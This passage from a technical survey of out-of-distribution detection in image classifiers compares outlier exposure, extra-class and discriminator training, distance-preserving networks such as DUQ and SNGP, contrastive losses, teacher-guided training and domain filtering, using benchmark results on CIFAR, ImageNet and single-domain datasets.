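The last two rows correspond to an example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, in which a classifier must identify the country that issued a one-euro coin. Half the training photographs show the side that is the same for every country, so the best prediction for those photographs gives every country equal probability. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to make the same prediction for the auxiliary outliers, which are poker chips. MSP therefore can't distinguish the chips from the common side of the coins, and the loss doesn't train the encoder to separate them either. An extra class for outliers separates them easily.

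### Which methods are equivalent

A binary discriminator is a network whose only task is to tell training pictures from outliers, and its ideal output is $r(x)$. Bitterwolf and colleagues call two scores equivalent if one is a strictly increasing function of the other. Equivalent scores rank all inputs identically, so they have the same AUROC and FPR@95 on any data.

By this definition, the extra class is equivalent to the discriminator, and so is a version of the energy score in which the designer fine-tunes the classifier until the energy is low on training pictures and high on outliers. The ideal log-sum-exp then rises linearly with $r(x)$, while the class probabilities stay those of an ordinary classifier. This is possible because cross-entropy doesn't constrain the overall level of the logits, so the added loss can make that level track the ratio. Outlier exposure scored by MSP is not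 equivalent to the discriminator, because its score also depends on label uncertainty.

The theorem describes ideal solutions, which a real network may approach very slowly or not at all. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of network with each method, using nearly nine million pictures from the OpenImages collection as outliers. These are the shares of OOD inputs that the detectors accepted (FPR@95):

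| Method and score | CIFAR-10: house numbers | CIFAR-10: CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10: mean | CIFAR-100: house numbers | CIFAR-100: CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, MSP | 48% | 60% | 53% | 76% | 81% | 68% |
| Outlier exposure, MSP | 10% | 54% | 15% | 47% | 85% | 35% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 10% | 66% | 19% | 39% | 93% | 36% |
| Extra class, $r(x)$ | 2% | 72% | 19% | 12% | 94% | 31% |
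| Extra class, top known class | 8% | 55% | 17% | 37% | 85% | 33% |
| Discriminator on a shared encoder | 5% | 78% | 20% | 11% | 95% | 32% |

The name before each colon is the dataset the classifier was trained on, and the name after it is the OOD set. The five methods that use outliers have similar means, as Bitterwolf and colleagues emphasise, but those means also include noise images and other sets that these methods detect almost perfectly. The methods differ much more in the individual columns. The discriminator and the extra class scored by $r(x)$ are the best on house numbers and the worst on near OOD, where they do worse than an ordinary classifier trained without outliers. Energy fine-tuning, which should ideally rank inputs the same way, is also weak on near OOD but does not match them on house numbers.

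The discriminator for CIFAR-100 accepted only 0.08% of new OpenImages pictures, but it accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures, the same share that random scores would give. Both CIFAR datasets are subsets of an older collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, and the discriminator also accepted 85% of other pictures from that collection. It had apparently learned to recognise the collection, perhaps from the way its pictures were shrunk, and had learned very little about which objects were new.

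Label uncertainty is therefore a useful fallback when the test outliers don't resemble the auxiliary ones. In that case $r(x)$ makes the wrong comparison, and doubt between the known classes may be the only signal left. If the test outliers do resemble the auxiliary ones, $r(x)$ alone would be ideal, and including label uncertainty makes the score worse. For an unknown situation, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the top known-class probability from a network with an extra class or a discriminator as the safest choice, since it is high only if the input looks like training data and has a clear label.

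Training on outliers can also improve the encoder. When a CIFAR-10 classifier shared its encoder with the discriminator, the mean FPR@95 of the classifier's MSP alone fell from 53% to 29%, although the classifier's own loss was plain cross-entropy on training pictures. Training to tell CIFAR-10 from OpenImages evidently led the encoder to learn features that the labels didn't require. On CIFAR-100, the same arrangement made no real difference (67% against 68%).

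### Outliers unlike those in training

Li and colleagues object that a network trained with outlier exposure can still only assign inputs to the known classes, and that features that help detect one kind of outlier often don't help detect another. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using images from a version of TinyImageNet as outliers. Detection improved on most sets of unseen classes, but not on handwritten digits.

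They suggest that digits are too different from natural pictures for the training to carry over. That can't be a general rule. Noise images are even less like natural pictures, yet in experiments by Bitterwolf and colleagues, outlier exposure reduced the share of uniform noise accepted from 18% to zero. Like ordinary cross-entropy, the loss doesn't constrain the output for inputs that would appear in neither the training data nor the auxiliary outliers, so the result for digits depends on how the network extrapolates.

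Adding an extra class for outliers gives the network another possible answer. Li and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. When they showed it the remaining classes, it recognised bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as outliers, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

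A test with only two outlier classes is weak evidence of what a large collection could do. The near-OOD columns in the table above are more worrying, because there the extra class was trained on millions of varied pictures and failed in much the same way. Li and colleagues conclude that an "anything else" class can work if its examples share some structure and represent the inputs the system will meet. They doubt this is realistic for a self-driving car, where each unexpected input is different from the last.

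### What it costs the classifier

The same ResNet-18 lost some accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and over 10% on pictures with a covariate shift. The loss on shifted pictures matters because a system should usually keep working in fog or with a new camera.

The ideal solution to outlier exposure scales every class's probability down by the same factor and then adds the same amount to each. The most likely class stays the most likely, so the ideal solution doesn't explain the loss of accuracy. But the margin between classes shrinks. Suppose an ordinary classifier gives a foggy picture a probability of 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat". If a network trained with outlier exposure treats the picture as 95% likely to be an outlier, the ideal probabilities for ten classes are 0.14 for "dog" and 0.10 for "cat". A small error in the network's estimates can then change the label.

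It is less clear whether training on outliers lowers accuracy on ordinary test pictures. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured an accuracy of 95.2% for a plain CIFAR-10 classifier and 95.1% for one trained with outlier exposure, and they found no loss on CIFAR-100. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards In-Distribution Compatible Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that accuracy fell from 95.1% to 94.9% when they trained from scratch, but rose slightly when they fine-tuned an already trained classifier on outliers. With energy training from scratch, accuracy fell to 94.1%.

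They propose three causes. The first is a conflict between gradients. For an outlier, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of class $k$ is proportional to

$$p_\theta(k \mid x) - \frac{1}{K}$$

Suppose a ten-class network gives an outlier a probability of 0.91 for "truck" and 0.01 for every other class. Training on this outlier lowers the truck logit, where the derivative of the loss is 0.81, but it also raises the logits for cat, frog and the other seven classes, where the derivative is −0.09 each. Ordinary training raises only the logit of the correct class. Energy training doesn't raise any logits on outliers, but on training pictures it raises all of them, including those of the wrong classes.

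The other two causes concern where features lie. In a simple example with a single feature, one class clusters around −1, another around 1, and an outlier lies at 5. The logit of the second class keeps rising with the feature, so the outlier gets a higher logit than any real member of the class, despite being far from all of them. Wu and colleagues call this false likelihood. Outlier exposure then moves the outlier towards 0, where the two classes are equally probable. On the way, the outlier passes through the cluster at 1. For a while, the last layer is trained to produce a confident prediction for the class members and equal probabilities for the outlier, although their features are nearly identical.

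Their own method replaces the last layer with distances to learned class centres. It pulls each training picture towards the centre of its class and pushes outliers away from the nearest centre. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 96.4%, higher than the plain classifier's, and FPR@95 on CIFAR-100 pictures fell from 27% with outlier exposure to 22%. All the methods in this comparison used Tiny Images as outliers, which match CIFAR unusually well. The creators of Tiny Images have since withdrawn the collection because it contains offensive pictures.

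The separate tests suggest that the conflicting gradients matter more than the last layer. Changing only the last layer in energy training left accuracy at about 94%. Keeping the ordinary last layer but using a loss without the gradient conflict raised accuracy to 95.8%, which is most of the full method's gain.

### Larger datasets

Good results on CIFAR have not carried over well to larger tasks. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* reports that outlier exposure raised the average AUROC of the maximum logit from 0.944 to 0.986 on six common OOD sets for CIFAR-10. The paper also covers ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet and on fine-grained sets of birds, cars and aircraft, and tested on unseen classes and covariate shifts. Their overall AUROC was 0.827 with ordinary training, 0.789 with pictures of places as outliers and 0.715 with YFCC15M, 15 million photographs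 from the web.

Performance fell most on the fine-grained sets. For the easier of two groups of unseen birds, the AUROC fell from 0.883 to 0.792 with places as the outliers and to 0.752 with web photographs. On ImageNet, places slightly raised the AUROC, from 0.803 to 0.824 on the easier unseen classes and from 0.751 to 0.756 on the harder ones.

Measurements of distance between features suggest that the auxiliary outliers overlapped with the test outliers on the CIFAR-10 benchmarks, so the network had in effect been trained on examples close to those in the test. For large datasets, it is hard to find outliers that cover the possible shifts. Variety alone is evidently not enough, since training on web photographs gave worse results overall than training on photographs of places. One possible reason is that the 15 million web photographs include many birds and cars, in which case the network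 would have been trained to give low confidence to its own classes.

### Outliers made from the training data

Some researchers avoid the search for suitable pictures by making outliers out of familiar ones. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, mix the features of two training pictures from different classes:

$$h_{\text{mix}} = \lambda h_i + (1 - \lambda) h_j$$

They first train the classifier until it reaches neural collapse, so that the class means all lie at about the same distance $m$ from the overall mean. A mixture of two class means lies closer in. With $C$ classes, its distance from the overall mean is

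$$m \sqrt{1 - 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\Big(1 + \frac{1}{C-1}\Big)}$$

which for ten classes and an even mixture is $0.67m$. A small additional network, discarded after training, then encourages the mixtures to settle at shorter distances than real features. A further penalty keeps them from pointing in the direction of any class. Since the mixtures never enter the classification loss, the classifier doesn't have to answer "unsure" for them.

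On near OOD, the method's AUROC was 0.924 for CIFAR-10, 0.831 for CIFAR-100 and 0.842 for a 200-class version of ImageNet. The best post-hoc detectors in the comparison reached 0.915 on CIFAR-10 and 0.816 on CIFAR-100. Accuracy stayed within about 0.2 percentage points of the ordinary classifier's on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and rose from 77.2% to 78.9% on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues report that the method also beat outlier exposure with real outliers on CIFAR-100, but they don't claim this for CIFAR-10.

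Each of these figures comes from the score that did best on that dataset: feature length on CIFAR-10, entropy on CIFAR-100 and MSP on ImageNet. The method tries to shape feature length, yet on CIFAR-100 the AUROC for feature length was 0.431, worse than chance. Wang and colleagues say they chose the scores using only held-out familiar pictures, but measuring how well a score separates familiar from unfamiliar pictures requires both kinds.

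The generator suits new objects that lie between the known classes, such as an animal that looks half cat and half dog. But every mixture is a weighted average of existing features, so after neural collapse it stays inside the class subspace. Training on these mixtures gives the network no examples of novelty that appears only in other directions.

Regmi (2024), in *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection*, presents ASCOOD, a method that makes outliers by altering training pictures. It finds the pixels that most affect the logit of the correct class and changes them heavily, leaving the rest mostly alone. For example, a picture of a gull over the sea becomes a picture of the sea with something unrecognisable above it. The network then learns to make low-confidence predictions on the altered pictures, as in outlier exposure.

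ASCOOD changes the pixels in the direction that raises the correct class's logit, so the ruined gull initially looks even more like a gull to the network. Changing them in the opposite direction makes an easier outlier. On a dataset of car models, the AUROC for closely related unfamiliar pictures was 0.919 with ASCOOD's outliers, 0.863 with the easier ones, and 0.854 with outliers made by shuffling the pixels.

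Regmi compared the method with outlier exposure on four datasets. The OOD pictures for Waterbirds (birds on land or water) and CelebA (celebrity faces) share misleading background features with the training data, while those for aircraft and cars closely resemble the known classes. The AUROCs were:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, MSP | 0.772 | 0.825 | 0.805 | 0.871 |
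| Outlier exposure | 0.926 | 0.702 | 0.829 | 0.856 |
| ASCOOD | 0.974 | 0.865 | 0.898 | 0.919 |

Outlier exposure did worse than ordinary training on two of the four datasets. However, its auxiliary outliers were a poor match for the test images. They were pictures of cars for Waterbirds and CelebA, and pictures of scenery for aircraft and cars. ASCOOD's outliers keep the familiar background but destroy the familiar object, so they resemble the images in the Waterbirds test.

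Regmi also rescales every feature vector to the same mean and spread, which fixes its length and limits overconfidence. Rescaling accounts for only a small part of the gain on aircraft, where the AUROC was already 0.887 without it. Accuracy rose by one to two percentage points on aircraft and cars and fell by less than one point on the other datasets.

ASCOOD is based on the assumption that an unfamiliar picture has a familiar setting but lacks the features of any known class. According to the familiarity hypothesis, classifiers already respond to this kind of novelty, and ASCOOD strengthens the response. The results on aircraft and cars suggest that it also leads the network to use finer details of the object, since a coarse outline may survive the damage.

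A lynx shown to a classifier of cats and dogs does not closely resemble the outliers that either ASCOOD or BootOOD generates. Its whiskers, ears and fur are intact, unlike those in ASCOOD's damaged pictures, and the encoder may place it in the middle of the cat cluster, far from BootOOD's mixtures.

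## Training a representation that keeps novelty visible

Several training methods try to stop the encoder from mapping a lynx onto the cats without using pictures of lynxes or any other outliers. They make the encoder keep differences between inputs even when those differences don't help predict the labels.

### Preserving distances

The most direct approach is to require that inputs which differ get features that differ. An encoder $h$ satisfies a two-sided Lipschitz condition if there are positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ such that, for every pair of inputs,

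$$L_1 \lVert x - x' \rVert \le \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \le L_2 \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The upper bound stops a small change in the input from causing a large change in the features. The lower bound keeps different inputs from collapsing to the same features. In the earlier two-input classifier, weight decay shrank $w_2$ to zero, so (2, 50) and (2, 0) had the same feature. With $L_1 = 0.1$, their features would have to be at least 5 apart. The upper bound alone would not keep them apart, because an encoder that gives every input the same features satisfies it.

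DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), which van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, pursues this condition with a penalty. It also replaces the usual last layer with distances. Each class $c$ has a weight matrix $W_c$ and a centroid $e_c$ of length $n$, and its score is

$$K_c(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert W_c h(x) - e_c \rVert^2}{2 n \sigma^2}\Big)$$

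where $\sigma$ sets how fast the score falls with distance. An input far from every centroid scores close to zero for every class, so the detector flags inputs whose highest score is low. The penalty is

$$\lambda \Big( \big\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c(x) \big\rVert^2 - 1 \Big)^2$$

The gradient measures how strongly the summed score responds to small changes in the input. The penalty pushes the gradient's length towards 1, whether it is above or below 1. In a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, when the penalty applied only to long gradients, the network assigned high certainty to regions far from the data.

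The penalty does not enforce the lower bound, because it controls only one direction at each input. In the two-input example, a gradient of (1, 0) has exactly the right length, but its $x_2$ component is zero. Van Amersfoort and colleagues raise this problem themselves and call their explanation speculative.

In experiments with CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, the penalty raised DUQ's AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927. An ordinary softmax network reached 0.906, so about two-thirds of the gain only made up for what the new last layer had lost. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%, and each training epoch took 103 seconds, compared with 27 without the penalty and 21 for an ordinary network. With clothing pictures as ID data and handwritten digits as OOD data, a light penalty raised the AUROC from 0.948 to 0.955, but one ten times stronger lowered it to 0.932.

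SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) obtains a real lower bound from the structure of the network. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), who introduced it in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, start from residual blocks, which add a correction $g(x)$ to their input. If the correction changes by at most $\alpha$ times as much as the input, with $\alpha < 1$, it can cancel only part of a difference:

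$$\lVert (x + g(x)) - (x' + g(x')) \rVert \ge (1 - \alpha) \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

To keep $\alpha$ small, SNGP estimates the spectral norm of each weight matrix at every training step. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If the norm exceeds a chosen limit, SNGP scales the matrix down.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth because the factors multiply. With 12 blocks and $\alpha = 0.5$, the lower constant is $0.5^{12} \approx 0.0002$, so two inputs 50 apart are only guaranteed to stay about 0.012 apart. No network can keep all inputs apart when it turns thousands of pixel values into a few hundred features, so the lower bound can hold at best for a restricted set of pictures. Liu and colleagues note, however, that distances can be preserved through a large reduction in dimension.

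SNGP also replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process whose uncertainty rises with distance from the training features. Liu and colleagues tested the two changes separately. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, for which higher is again better, on networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Network | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.781 | 0.835 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.974 | 0.859 |
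| Gaussian process layer only | 0.976 | 0.887 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.990 | 0.905 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.964 | 0.888 |

The new last layer alone did at least as well as the normalisation alone, which suggests that much of the ordinary network's weakness came from how it scored its features. For a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, neither change made any difference by itself, but the two together raised the result from 0.745 to 0.801. SNGP was almost as accurate as the ordinary network (95.9% against 96.0% on CIFAR-10) and took 6.3 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 3.9 for the ordinary network and 38 for the ensemble.

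### Why classification needs some collapse

An accurate classifier has to give similar features to pictures whose pixels differ a lot. If two photographs of the same truck, one in sun and one in shade, are 40 units apart in pixel space, a lower bound with $L_1 = 0.5$ keeps their features at least 20 units apart. No encoder that satisfies this bound can place both within 5 units of the average truck. The bound preserves differences in lighting as well as differences between a truck and something new.

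Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate the dilemma with an example in which the label depends on the sign of $x_1$, while $x_2$ is irrelevant and usually within a few units of zero. The right response to the input (1, 1000) depends on what $x_2$ measures, even though the training data are the same. The system should flag the input if $x_2$ is a medical measurement, but the classifier is right to ignore $x_2$ if it is the temperature on a distant planet.

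Liu and colleagues expect the two bounds together to preserve meaningful distances, because the upper one limits the response to meaningless pixel changes. Postels, Segu and colleagues doubt this in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), pointing out that spectral normalisation preserves Euclidean distance, which they consider meaningless for images. They trained networks on handwritten digits with various strengths of regularisation, rotated the test digits, and measured how well each network's uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones. DUQ's results tended to worsen as the penalty grew stronger (correlation −0.83). The only method whose results clearly tended to improve with stronger regularisation (0.76) has no distance constraint and instead requires features that allow the input to be reconstructed. They also found no strong link between distance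 regularisation and OOD detection. DUQ did not train successfully on CIFAR-100, because its centroids became too noisy with 100 classes.

Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) report in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* that two-sided constraints reduce collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. Detection improved on simple datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or tissue slides. The constraints also lowered accuracy under covariate shift. For example, when the encoder had to keep colour in its features, a digit classifier did worse on coloured digits. In the same experiments, reconstruction did not prevent collapse and improved detection only slightly, on simple data.

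Pretraining mattered more. With one of the two methods Charpentier and colleagues studied, pretraining on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100 raised the average detection result from 81.7% to 90.2%.

Some later work tightens the bounds. *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Lojasiewicz Networks* (2024) reports that SNGP's bound can be too loose to separate training points from OOD points even in the crescents problem, and proposes layers that satisfy chosen bounds by construction. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces DUQ's gradient penalty with a network of this kind. Tighter bounds ensure that the network meets the intended condition, but they also make it preserve pixel distances more faithfully, including the distance between the sunny truck and the shaded one.

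Other methods rely on pretraining for the lower bound. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) enforces only the upper bound, on the final layers, and assumes that the features of a pretrained vision transformer have not collapsed. Distance-preserving methods remain in use. For example, the uncertainty-estimation library *probly* (2026) includes DUQ and the related method DDU, which fits a Gaussian distribution to each class in the features of a spectrally normalised network.

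### Losses that compare pictures

Another way to keep more features is to train the encoder to tell individual pictures apart. SimCLR's contrastive loss pushes apart the representations of any two different pictures, even two trucks, so the encoder has to retain features that distinguish them. Supervised contrastive training instead pulls together the representations of all pictures in one class and pushes apart only those of different classes, which removes the reward for keeping differences within a class.

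The evidence on supervised contrastive training is mixed. Peng and colleagues found that it made nearest-neighbour detection much better on CIFAR-10, but Yang and colleagues (2025) found the reverse on ten single-domain datasets. They measured the false-alarm rate, which is the share of familiar pictures flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD pictures. When the OOD pictures came from other domains, the nearest-neighbour score's rate was 32.9% after supervised contrastive training and 25.8% after cross-entropy training. For Mahalanobis distance, the rates were 34.7% and 16.2%. However, the contrastive network started from random weights and the cross-entropy network from ImageNet weights, so pretraining may account for some of the difference.

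Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) compared training objectives more evenly in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*. They trained ResNet-18s with cross-entropy and three alternatives, five times each on three datasets.

The triplet loss compares a picture $a$ with a picture $p$ of the same class and a picture $n$ of another class. If $D$ is the squared distance between features, the loss is

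$$\max\big(0, \; D(a, p) - D(a, n) + 1\big)$$

With $D(a,p) = 0.5$ and $D(a,n) = 1.2$, the loss is 0.3. Once the other class is at least 1.5 away, the loss is zero and stops pulling members of the same class closer together. Training therefore doesn't have to shrink each class to a point, but it still doesn't reward features that fail to separate the classes.

The prototype loss uses one learned point $m_k$, called a prototype, for each class. It applies a softmax to the negative squared distances between a picture's representation and the prototypes, multiplied by a constant $\tau$. A small extra term pulls each picture's representation towards the prototype of its class.

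For each class, the average precision loss rewards the network for ranking pictures of that class above all other pictures. If a batch contains two trucks and they rank first and third by "truck" score, the precisions at those ranks are 1/1 and 2/3. Their average is 0.83, so the loss is 0.17.

The AUROCs were:

| Loss | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
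|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.882 | 0.910 | 0.809 | 0.805 | 0.835 | 0.912 |
| Prototype | 0.879 | 0.913 | 0.800 | 0.799 | 0.808 | 0.897 |
| Average precision | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.793 | 0.777 | 0.825 | 0.905 |
| Triplet | 0.889 | 0.923 | 0.770 | 0.805 | 0.744 | 0.847 |

Cross-entropy was the most consistent loss. It was slightly behind on CIFAR-10, best or nearly tied for best on CIFAR-100, and best on ImageNet-200, the 200-class version of ImageNet. The triplet loss did well with ten classes but scaled badly. Its classification accuracy on ImageNet-200 was 68.1%, compared with 86.7% for cross-entropy, so its weak detection there may be due more to a poorly trained classifier than to the shape of its features.

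The experiment does not show which loss keeps the most signal in the representation, because it did not test every loss with the same detection score. The triplet network used nearest-neighbour distance, while the other three used MSP or the entropy of their class probabilities. Genç and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

It matters most for the prototype loss. Expanding the squared distance gives

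$$-\tau \lVert h - m_k \rVert^2 = 2\tau \, m_k^\top h - \tau \lVert m_k \rVert^2 - \tau \lVert h \rVert^2$$

The last term is the same for every class, so the softmax cancels it. The remaining terms form an ordinary last layer with weights $2\tau m_k$ and offsets $-\tau \lVert m_k \rVert^2$. With a single feature, prototypes at −1 and 1, and $\tau = 0.1$, an input exactly on the second prototype gets an MSP of 0.60, while an input at 50, far from both, gets an MSP of almost 1. The distances are available, but the MSP discards the part that would show that the input at 50 is unfamiliar. DUQ avoids this because its class scores do not have to add up to one.

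The pull towards the prototypes also had a weight of at most 0.01, so the study hardly tests whether compact classes are harmful, as Ray found. It does not cover losses designed for detection, such as the one Ming and colleagues proposed in 2023 for learning hyperspherical embeddings.

### Learning from a teacher

Frozen DINOv2 features reveal other domains almost perfectly but have trouble with new classes. Supervised features are better at new classes and worse at other domains. Teacher-guided training, which Yang and colleagues (2026) propose as a remedy for domain-sensitivity collapse, transfers part of DINOv2's sensitivity to a classifier in four steps:

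1. Run the training pictures through a frozen DINOv2, the teacher. Compute the mean of its features $u(x)$ for each class and the overall mean $\mu$.
2. Remove the directions that separate the class means. If $P$ is the projection onto those directions, the remainder is $u_{\text{dom}}(x) = (I - P)(u(x) - \mu)$.
3. Train the classifier, the student, with cross-entropy. At the same time, train a small auxiliary head to predict the direction of $u_{\text{dom}}(x)$ from the student's features. The added loss is one minus the cosine of the angle between the prediction and the target.
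4. Discard the teacher and the auxiliary head, and apply any post-hoc detector to the student.

Suppose the teacher has three features for tissue slides. The first separates two tissue types, with class means of 3 and 1. The second varies with the staining and averages 0. The third is 1 for every slide and 0 for other kinds of picture. For a slide with teacher features (2.9, 0.4, 1), subtracting the overall mean gives (0.9, 0.4, 0), and then removing the class direction gives (0, 0.4, 0).

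The third feature, which identifies a tissue slide most directly, no longer appears in the target. The student learns to represent staining, and detection then depends on whether a texture photograph produces unusual values for features like staining. For the same reason, the method could not recover $x_2$ in the two-input example, since $x_2$ is 0 in all the training data.

Real domains apparently have few features that are so perfectly constant, because the method helped a good deal. These are the average false-alarm rates of ResNet-50 students on eight single-domain datasets:

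| Score | Other domains, ordinary | Other domains, with teacher | Unseen classes, ordinary | Unseen classes, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 25.55% | 13.94% | 70.12% | 59.07% |
| ViM | 26.43% | 15.65% | 70.12% | 60.68% |
| Nearest neighbour | 34.98% | 22.71% | 70.28% | 68.39% |
| MSP | 51.31% | 42.18% | 73.01% | 66.72% |

ViM combines the logits with the length of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training data. For other domains, Yang and colleagues report falls of 11.61 points for Mahalanobis distance, 10.78 for ViM and 12.87 for nearest-neighbour distance, although their averages for nearest-neighbour distance differ by 12.27. The student closed a little under half of the gap between its own Mahalanobis result and the frozen teacher's 1.09%.

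The improvement on unseen classes is more surprising, since the teacher's rate there was 81%. One possible reason is that variation within the known classes, such as the grain of a rock, also helps to distinguish a new class. That could explain why accuracy rose from 67% to 74% on Rock and from 53% to 58% on Food. Accuracy fell from 85% to 81% on Yoga, and stayed level or rose slightly on the other datasets.

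A student that was itself a DINOv2 gained much less. Its Mahalanobis rate for other domains fell only from 22.3% to 21.5%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a student with the same starting weights as its teacher has little to learn from it.

The weight of the teacher's loss is hard to choose without OOD data. On satellite images, with other domains as OOD data, the energy score had false-alarm rates of 21%, 10%, 23% and 20% at weights of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. ReAct's rates at the same weights were 36%, 29%, 15% and 15%. Mahalanobis distance stayed below 5% at every weight. Choosing a good weight therefore takes more luck, or more knowledge of future inputs, for a logit-based score than for a distance-based one.

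### Checking the domain first

Domain filtering, from the 2025 study, keeps the two kinds of feature in separate networks. Harun and colleagues also used separate spaces, but both of theirs belonged to one network. Here the first stage measures how far a picture lies from its 50th-nearest training picture in frozen DINOv2 features, and flags it if the distance exceeds a threshold $t_d$. The designer sets the threshold so that 99% of training pictures pass:

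$$P\big(d_{50}(x) \le t_d\big) = 0.99$$

A picture that passes goes on to an ordinary detector, which works on the supervised network's features and looks for new classes.

With nearest-neighbour distance as the second stage on a ResNet-50, the filter cut the average false-alarm rate for other domains from 25.8% to 2.5%. The rate for unseen classes barely changed, from 64.4% to 64.3%, because pictures of those classes pass the filter. With ReAct as the second stage, the rate for other domains fell from 47.7% to 4.1%. On tissue slides, ReAct alone had a rate of 41% against chest X-rays, and the filter reduced it to 0.4%. This kind of mix-up could easily happen in a hospital.

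With Mahalanobis distance as the second stage, the average fell only from 16.2% to 11.8%. Such a small drop is odd because the filter rejects the same pictures whatever the second stage is. The cause is probably how the implementation merges the two stages' scores into one ranking, in which case the weak result would be due more to the software than to the idea.

If a fixed threshold accepts 99% of familiar pictures, the system flags at least 1% of them, however good the second stage is. Raising that percentage works in a narrow domain but not in a varied one such as Rock, where a few odd training pictures had already loosened the threshold too much at 99%. The averages above exclude Rock.

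The filter also relies on every legitimate picture coming from the training domain. After a satellite operator upgrades a sensor, the filter may reject pictures of forests and rivers that the classifier could still label correctly. Yang and colleagues count such upgrades among the changes a detector should catch, which is reasonable if nobody has checked the classifier on the new sensor. If the system is meant to keep working through the upgrade, it needs new reference pictures or a looser threshold.

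### What each remedy can repair

The remedies make different bets about future inputs:

| Remedy | New inputs it suits | Accuracy | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | Far from the training data in pixel distance | 1 point lower on CIFAR-10 | Training about five times as long |
| SNGP | The same | Almost unchanged | Prediction 1.6 times as long |
| Triplet loss | Different in features that separate the known classes | 1 to 19 points lower | A search through the training features for each prediction |
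| Outlier training | Similar to the chosen outliers | Usually within a point on ordinary pictures | Extra training pictures |
| Teacher-guided training | Unusual in features that vary within the training domain | From 4 points lower to 8 higher | A teacher, during training only |
| Domain filtering | From another domain | Unchanged on accepted pictures | A second network and a search for each prediction |

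The methods also address different failures. If the encoder in the classifier of granite, marble and slate gives sandstone the same features as granite, only changing the encoder can help. SNGP's lower bound prevents its residual blocks from making the two exactly the same, but the difference it guarantees can be tiny. Teacher-guided training may preserve a useful difference if sandstone has an unusual grain or colour. Domain filtering adds an encoder that retains this information, but it tests only whether the picture shows a rock, so it would accept sandstone.

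If an unfamiliar input's features differ from familiar ones along only a few unknown directions, none of the methods that train without outliers identifies those directions. Keeping more features can make the difference harder to detect, because every irrelevant direction adds noise to a distance. On tissue slides, teacher-guided training raised the effective rank from 5.2 to 12.1, and its better Mahalanobis results suggest that the added signal outweighed the added noise, at least on average. Training with outliers can identify useful directions, but only those that distinguish the chosen outliers from familiar inputs.

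If the features contain a difference that doesn't affect the last layer's output, the distance-based layers of DUQ and SNGP can use it. A post-hoc distance score can also use it without changing the classifier or its accuracy, so it is the easiest option to try first.

New classes from a familiar domain remain the hardest to detect. The lowest average false-alarm rate for these classes in the teacher experiments was 59%, and Yang and colleagues describe the problem as largely unsolved.
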